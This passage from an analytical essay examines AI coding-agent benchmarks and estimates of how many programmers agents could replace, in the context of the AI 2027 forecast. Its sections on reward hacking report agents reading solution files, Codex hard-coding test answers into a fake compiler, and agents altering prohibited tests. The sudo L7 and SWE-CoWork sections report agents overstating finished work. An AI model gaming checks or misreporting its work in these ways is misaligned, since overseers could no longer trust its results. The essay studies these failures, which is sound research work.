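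Some older forecasts divided computing power by an estimate of the human brain's processing rate. For OpenAI's chips, that method gives only about 100,000 workers. Estimates for the same company on the same date range from 100,000 to 80 million depending on the method, so any single figure is very uncertain.

A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar estimate for the whole industry. They used forecasts of memory-chip shipments from 2025 to 2027 to work out how many AI chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable current models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, Li and Bye estimate that the United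 States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

These totals assume that every chip runs agents and none trains new models, but they can still be used to check *AI 2027*. Dean expects each of the largest AI companies to have 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If a company had that share of Li and Bye's agents and used 6% of them for research, it could run about 300,000 to 2 million research agents. Dean forecasts 600,000 copies in the last quarter of 2027, which is within that range. The scenario's number looks plausible, though Dean's copies may run faster than the agents Li and Bye count.

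Estimates like these go out of date quickly, partly because newer chips are much better at running agents. In Nvidia's results on a benchmark of coding agents, reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once and an older H200 ran only 1.4. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that inference capacity grew 4.6 times while computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. An estimate that scales up agents in proportion to H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in inference capacity.

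Li and Bye say their comparison covers only working hours. An agent can produce more in an hour than a programmer, or nothing usable.

### From thinking speed to finished work

Models often need more tokens than people to do the same job. On Epoch's figures, GPT-5 used 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's work that takes a person about 240,000, or 3 to 33 times as many. A copy that runs at 30 times human thinking speed but needs 33 times as many tokens finishes slightly later than the person. At the low end of that range, it finishes about nine times as fast. Later models may well use fewer tokens, but the scenario's 30-fold speed-up requires agents to use no more than the best human coder would.

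Human thinking speed is also uncertain. Dean's summary equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words a second. Epoch's figure is 380 words a minute, or a little over 6 a second. By Epoch's figure, Dean's 230 tokens a second would be about 28 times human speed rather than 20.

Timing finished tasks avoids both problems. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated that AI systems worked roughly five times as fast as humans on average across METR's tasks. That estimate is old, and METR's tasks involve much less waiting than work inside an AI company, but it shows that the starting point was far below 30.

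By Amdahl's law, time spent waiting also limits how much faster an agent can be overall. Suppose a task takes an engineer eight hours, including one hour waiting for tests to run. An agent that does the rest 30 times as fast needs 14 minutes for its own work but still waits an hour, so it finishes in 74 minutes, about 6.5 times as fast as the engineer. If waiting takes up more than a thirtieth of the engineer's time, no agent can be 30 times as fast overall unless the tests run faster.

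Replacing the speedup of 30 with 6.5 in the *AI 2027* claim reduces the simple product from 1.5 million programmers to 325,000. The square-root rule squares the speedup, and therefore any error in it, so that estimate falls from 45 million to about 2.1 million.

An agent can work on something else while it waits, as people do. That keeps total output up but doesn't finish the first task any sooner. In AI research the waits can be long, because training a model to test an idea may take days or weeks. Trammell points out that more chips let a company run more experiments at once, but that each experiment has steps that must happen in order, and only faster chips or better methods would shorten it.

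The forecasters accept much of this. In the AI Futures Project's model, better coding automation matters less as computing power for experiments becomes the bottleneck. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, expects companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments, which would recover some of the lost speed.

Failed attempts also reduce the number of programmer-equivalents. If agents fail at half their tasks, 25,000 scaffolds finish only as many tasks as 12,500 reliable ones would. Running the failed tasks again helps if the failures were due to chance, but not if the agent lacks a skill the task requires.

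An agent's failures cost much more when an engineer has to find them than when automatic tests can. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour-long debugging task for $1 to $10, while an engineer would cost $50 to $100. If the agent succeeds half the time and an engineer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, a finished task takes two attempts on average. That costs $2 to $20 for the AI and $25 to $50 for the checking, which is still less than having the engineer do the task. If the agent succeeds only a quarter of the time, the checking alone costs as much as the engineer doing the task. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but that doesn't reduce the cost of the engineer's 15 minutes. Automatic tests can replace some of the checking if they catch the agent's mistakes.

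## Testing agents on whole programs with exact specifications

The best agents now pass almost all tests built on small bug fixes, so these tests no longer distinguish between them. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 95% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from popular Python projects, according to Digital Applied (2026).

Researchers now test agents by having them build whole programs. This is closer in scale to matching the work of thousands of programmers, because the agent has to choose a structure and keep many details consistent with it for hours or days. Grading such work by hand would take too long, so these tests use exact specifications, which let a computer check most of the details.

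### Rebuilding programs without their source code

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch developed with METR. An agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities (small tools for jobs such as handling text), programming language interpreters, bioinformatics toolkits, and cryptography and compression programs. Users run all of them by typing commands, so the output is easy to record and compare.

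The agent may run the original program with any input and see the output, but it can't read the program's code. The agent also gets the documentation and a set of example tests. Epoch AI treats all of this as the specification. The correct output is whatever the original program prints, and the agent decides how to produce it.

The agent works in a sealed-off environment with no internet access, where it can edit files, run commands and check its program against the visible tests without ending the session. After the agent submits the program, Epoch moves the code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program and checks that the two programs' output matches exactly. Each target has hundreds to thousands of tests. On average, 34% of them are hidden from the agent while it works, so a program that only stores the answers to the visible tests will fail. When Epoch explicitly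 told agents to cheat, none succeeded with the current scaffold.

In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a little-used command for changing dates.

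MirrorCode counts a program as solved only if it passes every test, so gotree still counts as unsolved. This rule is hard to meet for programs with many tests. If a program had an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,001 tests, it would pass all of them only 13.5% of the time.

Epoch also lets agents use much more computing. Many coding benchmarks stop an agent after it has spent $1 to $10, even on tasks that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. It presumably didn't fully solve the program, because no model had solved any of the large programs when Epoch published its results.

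The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports June solve rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the models could reliably rebuild the small programs. Epoch estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Failed runs usually still passed at least 90% of the tests.

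Epoch's public leaderboard uses a harder version of the test, so its scores aren't comparable with those. It drops the ten small programs and has agents rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, generally Go and the much rarer Ada. Agents get three attempts, each with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens. If Opus 4.7 solved all ten small programs in June and every program counted equally, its 56% score would mean it solved the equivalent of four of the other 15, or about 27%.

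Newer models have made progress on a related test, in which agents rewrite programs in a different programming language. On 29 October 2026, Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 69.8% accuracy, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 67.7%. Claude Fable 5, which had come close to the maximum score on bug fixes in June, scored 55.1%. Costs varied far more than scores. GPT-6.1 Sol scored within five points of Claude Sonnet 5.5 but cost $6.51 a test, compared with $46.40 for Sonnet, and used about one-eighteenth as many tokens.

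### Why exact checking keeps an agent on course

Rebuilding a program suits agents unusually well because they can easily check whether each part is right. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in March 2026 that this explains much of their success on very large jobs. On other work, agents often make poor decisions and then fail to notice. When they have a good set of tests, which they can often write themselves, a failed test exposes the mistake and they can keep trying until it passes. They can also rerun the old tests after each change to check that a fix hasn't broken something else.

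A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one out of every 200 steps and repairs every mistake that the tests catch, but any remaining mistake ruins the program. The table gives the agent's chance of producing a correct program.

| Share of mistakes that tests catch | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0.7% | Almost zero |
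| 90% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

If the tests miss a tenth as many mistakes, the agent can do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success. Real agents can't repair everything they find, and many bugs do little harm, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the pattern may help explain why Greenblatt put time horizons about 20 times longer on this kind of work than on METR's tasks.

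According to Greenblatt, easy checking also helps AI companies train models, because they can reward correct answers automatically, but an agent's ability to check its own work seems to matter more. Greenblatt thinks performance drops a lot when the agent can't check its work, even if the company could still check the answers during training. Greenblatt expects a smaller additional drop when the company can't easily check them either.

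Good tests are not enough for programs that need a new idea, or whose parts interact so closely that somebody has to work out the whole design first. An agent is unlikely to arrive at such a design through many small repairs. Greenblatt gives the example of distributed systems, in which many computers work together.

Greenblatt tested agents on two easily checked software projects, each of which would take perhaps 3 to 30 person-years, and judged that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work, or about 1% to 33% of a whole project. One result rivalled a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other was probably impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance at the start and later had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to continue when they stopped too early.

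Greenblatt didn't identify the projects, so outsiders can't check the estimate of months, which makes these reports less solid than the MirrorCode results. Greenblatt also gave the agents an AI research task on which earlier researchers had made most of the easy gains. The agents made only a few days' to just over a week's progress on it, mainly because they were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

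MirrorCode may understate what agents can do, since Epoch uses a simple scaffold and Greenblatt expects better scaffolds to help considerably with rebuilding software. The length of task an agent can handle also depends heavily on the success rate required. Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 agents would have a time horizon of years to decades on easily checked work at a 50% success rate, but more like hours or days at 90%.

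### Larger projects and shorter deadlines

Agents did much worse on another set of large projects with automatic tests. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) describes 20 tasks that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Eight involve reproducing existing software tools, including one in which the agent rewrites Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers, in the language Rust. Five involve copying products such as Slack and Excel, five involve machine learning, and two involve finding better solutions to difficult optimisation problems.

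The instructions describe the required result and leave the method to the agent. Most tasks include some visible tests, but the score depends on stricter hidden tests, of which the Kubernetes task has about 3,600. For four of the product copies, a separate AI agent also uses the finished program on screen to check whether it works for a user, and the task receives the lower of the hidden-test score and this agent's score.

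Desai and colleagues tried 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, 1,300 runs in total. No combination succeeded more than 30% of the time. They tested models available in the first half of 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the newest models would probably do better.

The time limits also kept scores down. Agents had between 2 and 10 hours, depending on the task, and didn't know the limit. If the longest task had the longest limit, the agent had to work 40 times as fast as an expert to finish it. Among the 526 failed runs that Desai and colleagues classified, 31% ran out of time. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that the same agents would fail if they had the week that MirrorCode's leaderboard allows.

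In another 42% of the failures, the agent submitted code that didn't work. In all but two of the 526, there were signs that the agent had not checked its work properly, and better testing might have exposed the fault before submission. This fits Greenblatt's explanation, since exact tests help only if the agent runs them or writes its own. One weakness of the classification is that GPT-5.5 made it, and some of the failures were its own.

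More time might not have helped every run, because some agents got stuck. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Claude Code succeeded in 42% of the runs with the least such repetition and 3% of those with the most. When Desai and colleagues compared runs on the same task, they found that the fifth using the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, while the fifth using the most succeeded 8.3% of the time.

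The models wrote only about 0.5% of those tokens. The rest were mainly old text that the scaffold sent back to the model with each request. At that rate, MirrorCode's budget of 10 billion tokens would allow about 50 million tokens of new output.

### Writing to the tests

An agent can also raise its score without building a better program, which researchers call reward hacking. In 13.8% of the SWE-Marathon runs, the agent appeared to try to get around the tests, for example by reading a file that held the solution. In 10.2% of runs, the submitted program contained such a trick. The safeguards caught all 132 of these programs, though the audit could count only tricks that left a trace. GPT-5.5 submitted a program with a trick in 26% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

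*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far passing the visible tests overstates a program's quality. Its 30 tasks range from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads data files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests mostly check the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the results. A held-out test would do both in a single query.

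If an agent's program passes a share *V* of the visible tests and a share *T* of the held-out ones, the gap is *V* − *T*. The specification already requires features to work together, so a correct program would pass both sets and have a gap of zero.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their held-out scores were much lower. The gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 percentage points. Large programs had the worst gaps, up to 100 points for tasks of more than 25,000 lines compared with 21 points for tasks of fewer than 10,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th-percentile gap grows by 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in size. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, and some small programs also had substantial gaps.

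The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answer to each test in that table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The surrounding software kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the genuine compiler.

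Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but couldn't share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

Much of the gap, all of which Zhao and colleagues call reward hacking, may be ordinary failure. They added tests of combined features to the visible set, which should help an agent that can do the work but has been pursuing the wrong goal. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9. But the compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and the gaps on several other tasks hardly changed, which suggests that the agents found the combinations hard to program.

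MirrorCode is less exposed to this problem because the agent can create tests by running the original program on new inputs. A SpecBench agent has only the written specification and an average of 59 visible tests. The SpecBench results also come from older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Stronger models had smaller gaps in the study, so the newest ones may do better.

Even a thorough test suite can leave out a whole type of requirement. Several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler and tested it on a standard set of more than 900 programs, all of which it handled correctly. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of its failures were on invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. It should have rejected these but accepted them, because the tests used to develop it included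 only valid programs.

The compiler is also weaker evidence of independent work than it may seem. Greenblatt says Claude wrote it almost entirely autonomously, but Zhao and colleagues say that people supervised the work continuously.

### Memorised programs

MirrorCode's targets are open-source programs, so the models' training data probably included the original code. A model that has memorized the code could rebuild the program much more easily than write a new one.

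Epoch AI compared the results with signs that the models had memorised the programs. Models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they seemed to have memorised. This suggests that memorisation wasn't the main reason for success, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

Checks for memorisation can miss some of it because, as Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, a model may reproduce the logic of code it has seen without copying the text. They looked for this by comparing two versions of the same model, only one of which had trained on the code. Having agents write in Ada makes it harder for them to reproduce a memorised program written in Go, but they could still reuse its design.

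Epoch keeps three of the 25 programs private, which makes it harder for companies to train models on them, but models may still have seen the original code if it is public. In Greenblatt's work, agents also did well on some very large tasks that had no solutions on the internet, which is some further reassurance. Memory probably inflates some MirrorCode scores, but it's unlikely to account for most of the success. Programs written after a model's training ended would be a much better test.

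### Passing the tests and making a usable product

MirrorCode checks only whether a program produces the right output, not whether it is secure, fast or easy to change. Some SWE-Marathon tasks test speed or how well a product works for its users, but their scores are weak evidence of how easy the code would be to maintain.

Results can change considerably when grading includes design quality. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a "basic" solve rate and a "tasteful" rate that also counts design quality, on a benchmark that includes adding features to software.

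| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest basic solve rate but the lowest tasteful solve rate. Design is partly a matter of opinion, so another judge might give different scores. Still, a company that chose an agent by its basic rate could get code its engineers wouldn't want to keep.

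Strict scoring can also hide useful work. Many people would use a copy of gotree that fails one test in 2,001, and companies routinely sell software with known bugs. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether a program that passes 90% of its tests is a good starting point for an engineer or needs a complete redesign, as a database would if its features couldn't share information.

Poor code may matter less if agents can maintain it themselves. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests whether they can by giving an agent a series of large requests on the same program. Each request starts from the code the agent has already written, so a poor early decision can make later work harder. The requests are well defined, the agent has several hours for each, and the reference solutions run to tens of thousands of lines.

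### How much real work has an exact specification

Programmers rarely start with a working copy of the program they need to write. The developers of gotree had to decide what its commands should do and which unusual cases mattered. An agent rebuilding it can find the answers by running the original. MirrorCode therefore tests large-scale coding and debugging, as well as internal program design, but provides little evidence about how well agents choose what to build.

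Some real work comes with exact specifications. A company may want to move an old program to a new language, replace a commercial tool or make existing code faster without changing what it does. Greenblatt's examples from AI research include writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise description and building simple internal tools. But most current AI research isn't this kind of work, because checking the result requires expensive experiments or good judgment. Greenblatt expects that AI systems that excelled only at easily checked tasks would speed up AI research only moderately before other work became the bottleneck.

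In METR's November 2026 tests, agents were also weaker on work that requires judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Gotree is about as large as the projects in the first step of the *AI 2027* forecast's path to a superhuman coder, but from the third step on, the agent no longer gets clear instructions or tests. Companies could make more of their work suitable for today's agents by writing detailed specifications and tests, but that would take skilled labour. Agents can write tests too, but an agent that has misunderstood what a customer wants may write tests that a program with the same mistake would pass.

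## Testing agents on work with unclear or scattered requirements

Before anyone can write an exact specification, someone has to find out what the program should do. On large projects, senior programmers usually do this. They also settle disagreements between colleagues and choose a design that other people can maintain.

Suppose a manager asks for "a way for customers to download their invoices". The finance department wants spreadsheets, the support team has already promised customers PDFs, and a two-year-old document describes a third format that the company has since dropped. The programmer has to discover these conflicts and get someone to resolve them. The programmer also has to choose a design. Copying the code that already prints invoices may be quickest, but colleagues would have to make every change to the tax rules in two places. Agents in MirrorCode don't have to find out what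 people want, because they have the original program to copy.

Automatic tests often miss poor design. METR (2025) examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that the code often worked but wasn't easy to use as is, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. Those early-2025 agents are far behind today's, but automatic tests can still miss these problems.

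### A simulated software company

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) made agents find out the requirements for themselves. The benchmark has 101 development assignments, each in a different real repository (the store that holds a program's code and its history). The reference solutions add an average of almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026).

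The agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words. It can read a project board, documents, old chats and past code changes, and it can message 26 colleagues, all played by another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Each colleague knows only part of what the agent needs, and about six of them typically hold the important requirements. Some colleagues redirect questions or put off answering. Antipov (2026) adds in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач* that some documents describe decisions the company has since rejected, and others contradict the chats. The agent has eight hours to work out what to build, build it, test it and write a handover note.

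Hidden tests then check the result. Some of these, called fail-to-pass tests, cover the new behaviour, so they fail on the old program and should pass on the finished one. An assignment counts as complete only if the agent has met every requirement and broken nothing that used to work.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
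| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues no messages in a typical run, and obtained about 2% of the requirements they held.

### How an agent can pass 63% of the tests and complete 8% of the assignments

Unlike the completion rate, the average share of tests passed includes partial work. If an agent passes every test on 8 out of 100 assignments and 60% of the tests on each of the other 92, its completion rate is 8% and its average is about 63%.

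Agents rarely complete an assignment, because each one has many requirements and the agent must meet all of them. The table shows the chance of completing an assignment if the agent meets each requirement with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | 5 requirements | 10 requirements | 20 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 79% | 31% | 9% | 0.9% |
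| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

An agent that gets nine out of ten requirements right would complete only one in eight assignments that have 20 requirements.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, or about eight per assignment. If it had an independent 63% chance of meeting each of eight requirements, it would complete about 2.5% of assignments, but it completed 7%. Its failures were probably concentrated in some assignments, while others went well throughout.

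*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap from a benchmark by the payments company Stripe. Agents that connected software to a payment system averaged 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

The completion rate is what matters if a company wants agents to work without programmers. If engineers will finish the job, the value of partial work depends on how quickly they can find what is missing.

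### Where the assignments went wrong

On average, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about items on the project board to the colleague responsible. But it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it often didn't follow up. Colleagues asked it to wait 450 times, and in 153 of those cases it never came back to the question, though Antipov reports that it still had several hours left.

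The agent sometimes learned a requirement but still failed to build it correctly. Of the failed tests that Lei and colleagues could connect to a requirement, 56% involved a requirement the agent already knew. In 49 runs, the agent stopped before completing the assignment, and on one project it declared the work finished while its notes still listed eight unsolved tasks.

To see how much the missing information mattered, Lei et al. gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. Both models' pass rates on the fail-to-pass tests rose by about 16 percentage points, to almost 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model completed more assignments. Although they had completed so few that a small improvement could have gone unnoticed, better answers from colleagues would not have been enough to raise completions much.

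The handover notes are a more serious problem if engineers are meant to finish the work. Of the 826 requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as done, 255 (31%) failed their tests, or about two and a half per assignment. Engineers would have to check all 826 to avoid releasing those faults. Cornelißen also reports that agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests.

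### Acting like a staff engineer

Some technology companies grade their engineers by level, from about L3 for a junior to L7 for a "staff" engineer. A junior usually receives a well-defined problem, while a staff engineer may receive a request as vague as "make this faster" and has to notice risks that nobody mentioned. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this staff-level work.

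A benchmark run by the company Surge AI has 60 tasks written by engineers at staff level or above. Of these, 38 use private code from three companies, including the roughly 250,000 lines of a money-management app. Agents are much less likely to have memorised private code than the open-source programs in MirrorCode. Ten of the requests rest on a false premise, which the agent should point out. In some tasks, the right answer is a review or a plan, with no new code.

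The people who wrote each task also wrote a list of criteria, which the agent never sees. Across all tasks there are 1,287 criteria, and 374 of them are important enough that missing one fails the whole attempt. Over half of those 374 concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent checked its work, warned the user of a danger or reported honestly. An AI grader, GPT-6 Sol, reads the record of the agent's session, inspects and runs the code, and decides whether the attempt meets each criterion.

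Each of 19 models made three attempts at every task. These were the pass rates in mid-November 2026:

| Model | Attempts passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31% |
| The other 13 models | 9% to 19% |

With only 60 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error between 7 and 13 points, so the order of the top three means little. The 20-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is too large to be chance and suggests that agents are improving quickly at this kind of work.

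Strict scoring affects these results too. Each task has about six criteria that an attempt must meet to pass. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would pass 53% of the time, which is close to Claude Fable 5.2's score. An agent can therefore show good judgment on most individual points and still pass only about half the time.

Heiner and colleagues describe three kinds of failure, one of which is missing a hidden danger. In one task, a user asks for a typo fix in a configuration file that describes the company's servers. The fix changes one line, but deploying it could replace a load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic among servers. A careful engineer would point this out before anyone deployed the change.

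Agents can also build more than they need to. A user of a charity app asked for donors to be able to split a donation between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app already had this feature, and the agent had come across the code for it. The company would have to maintain two systems for the same feature. Tests of the new code could not reveal this mistake because the code worked.

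The remaining kind is overstating what the work achieved. In a task about unreliable fraud labels in training data, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because its report began "I've fixed the fraud labeling" when it knew of problems that remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added and what it couldn't fix without the actual data. An employer who read both reports closely might still prefer Opus's work, but one with thousands of agents couldn't read every report that closely and would need the first line to be true.

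### Starting a project and taking one over

In *VibeSWEBench*, Islam, Ali and colleagues criticise most coding benchmarks for grading one answer to one tidy request. On real projects, developers give feedback and agents have to recover from their mistakes. The VibeSWEBench tasks include building a program from scratch, adding features to an existing one and repairing bugs.

In *AgentSWE* (October 2026), agents did poorly at delivering a working AI agent from a document describing a customer's needs and some example cases. The strongest averaged 19.1 when building one from scratch and 31.6 when editing an existing one. Agents often fitted their work to the examples or delivered something that looked complete but didn't work. OpenAI's Codex wrote the requirements, the cases and the grading criteria, so the customer was artificial.

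Programmers often inherit a project halfway through, after others have made many of the decisions. *Take It From Here* (2026) tested six combinations of model and scaffold on 37 such takeovers. Given the project's full history, the best combination, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, met every requirement in four takeovers (10.81%). The six combinations averaged 4.95%.

The average fell to 2.70% when agents were given only the relevant parts of the history, even though having less to read might be expected to help. The drop was from 11 complete deliveries to 6 across 222 attempts, so it is weak evidence that filtering the history does harm.

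### Whether the tests are fair

Simulated colleagues may make the work easier or harder than it would be in a real company. *CoworkerBench* (2026), another test in an artificial organisation, warns that simulated people may be more cooperative or patient than real ones. A real colleague might get annoyed at the fifth message, or might volunteer a fact that the agent didn't know to ask about. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), where agents build new software from a client's incomplete requirements, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, plays both the client and the supervisor and also judges the results. If it misreads a requirement, it could mislead the agent and then mark down the agent's work. The sudo L7 tasks have no colleagues, so an agent can ask questions only in its final report, which ends the attempt, whereas a staff engineer would ask before starting.

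Still, strict scoring and simulated colleagues don't always produce low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulated nine-hour days of general office work with 15 colleagues, and counted a day as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, although 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. These scores are weak evidence about coding because the work isn't programming, but they suggest that agents can already coordinate with colleagues fairly well, and that SWE-CoWork is difficult largely because it combines coordination with a big programming job. The top-scoring agents on SWE-CoWork also may not have been the strongest available. On sudo L7, Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate was 21 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

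Graders can also reject reasonable work. When two engineers judged the same sudo L7 criteria, they agreed on 85% of the verdicts, and three candidate AI graders agreed with the first engineer about as often. GPT-6 Sol, which sets the published scores, wasn't one of the three. Where the AI graders were unanimous, the engineers saw the AI verdict before giving their own, which may have inflated the agreement. Six verdicts decide each attempt, so 85% is not very high. If disagreements were independent, two engineers would agree on all six only 38% of the time. They would agree more often on whether the attempt passes, since missing any one criterion fails it, but many borderline attempts could go either way.

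Hidden tests have a similar weakness. Heiner and colleagues cite audits of popular coding benchmarks that found tests rejecting valid solutions. If many SWE-CoWork assignments contained even one such test, agents would fail those assignments however well they worked. That could help explain why giving agents complete requirements raised the share of tests passed but not the number of completed assignments. The false reports of finished work and the unanswered questions show that the agents also made many real mistakes.

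The choice of tasks also lowers scores. Every sudo L7 task started from a point where a leading model had failed, and CoworkerBench kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. Such tasks are useful for measuring progress, but a 52% pass rate on them doesn't mean an agent would fail half of a staff engineer's ordinary work. A company can get a more representative result by testing agents on its own code, as Databricks (2026) did with a codebase of several million lines.

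These benchmarks mostly lack a human score. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), an early simulation of a software company, included no data on how people performed, and Heiner and colleagues give no score for staff engineers on their 60 tasks. Without one, nobody can tell whether 52% is far below what a staff engineer would score or close to it. Under SWE-CoWork's present rules, a person might well complete fewer assignments than GPT-6 Astra, because few programmers could learn an unfamiliar codebase, question six colleagues and write 3,000 lines in eight hours. A fairer comparison would give experienced engineers the same assignments and hidden tests but as many weeks as they needed. If the engineers completed most of the assignments, the agents' low completion rate would reflect a real lack of skill. If they also failed most of them, the agents' low rate would be largely due to the tests or the scoring.

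## Estimating how long the same work would take people

Converting agents' output into a number of programmers requires an estimate of how long people would take to do the same work. Suppose agents finish 1,000 jobs in a week. They did the work of 1,000 full-time engineers if each job would take an engineer 40 hours, but of only 200 if each would take 8 hours. Any error in the estimated time changes the number of programmers by the same factor.

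Researchers have three ways to find out how long a task takes a person. They can pay skilled people to do the task and record how long they take, which is the most reliable method and the most expensive. They can ask experts to estimate the time, which is much quicker. Or they can ask an LLM judge, a language model that grades work or estimates a quantity in place of a person. This is cheap enough to do for thousands of tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026), for example, gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 a description of each task and reference points from easy to hard, and asked how many minutes an expert would need.

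A judge's time estimates can seem more accurate than they are. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used them for a whole benchmark, and a single curve fitted the progress of models from 2023 to 2026 very well. The curve would have fitted just as well if the judge had estimated every task at twice its true length.

### How METR times people

The best-known measure based on timing people is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR's suite before its latest update had 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to classify data. Typically about four people attempted each one. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks,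 METR couldn't get a valid time this way and used an expert's figure instead.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people METR timed as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR thinks its times are probably too long because these people have never seen the task before. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

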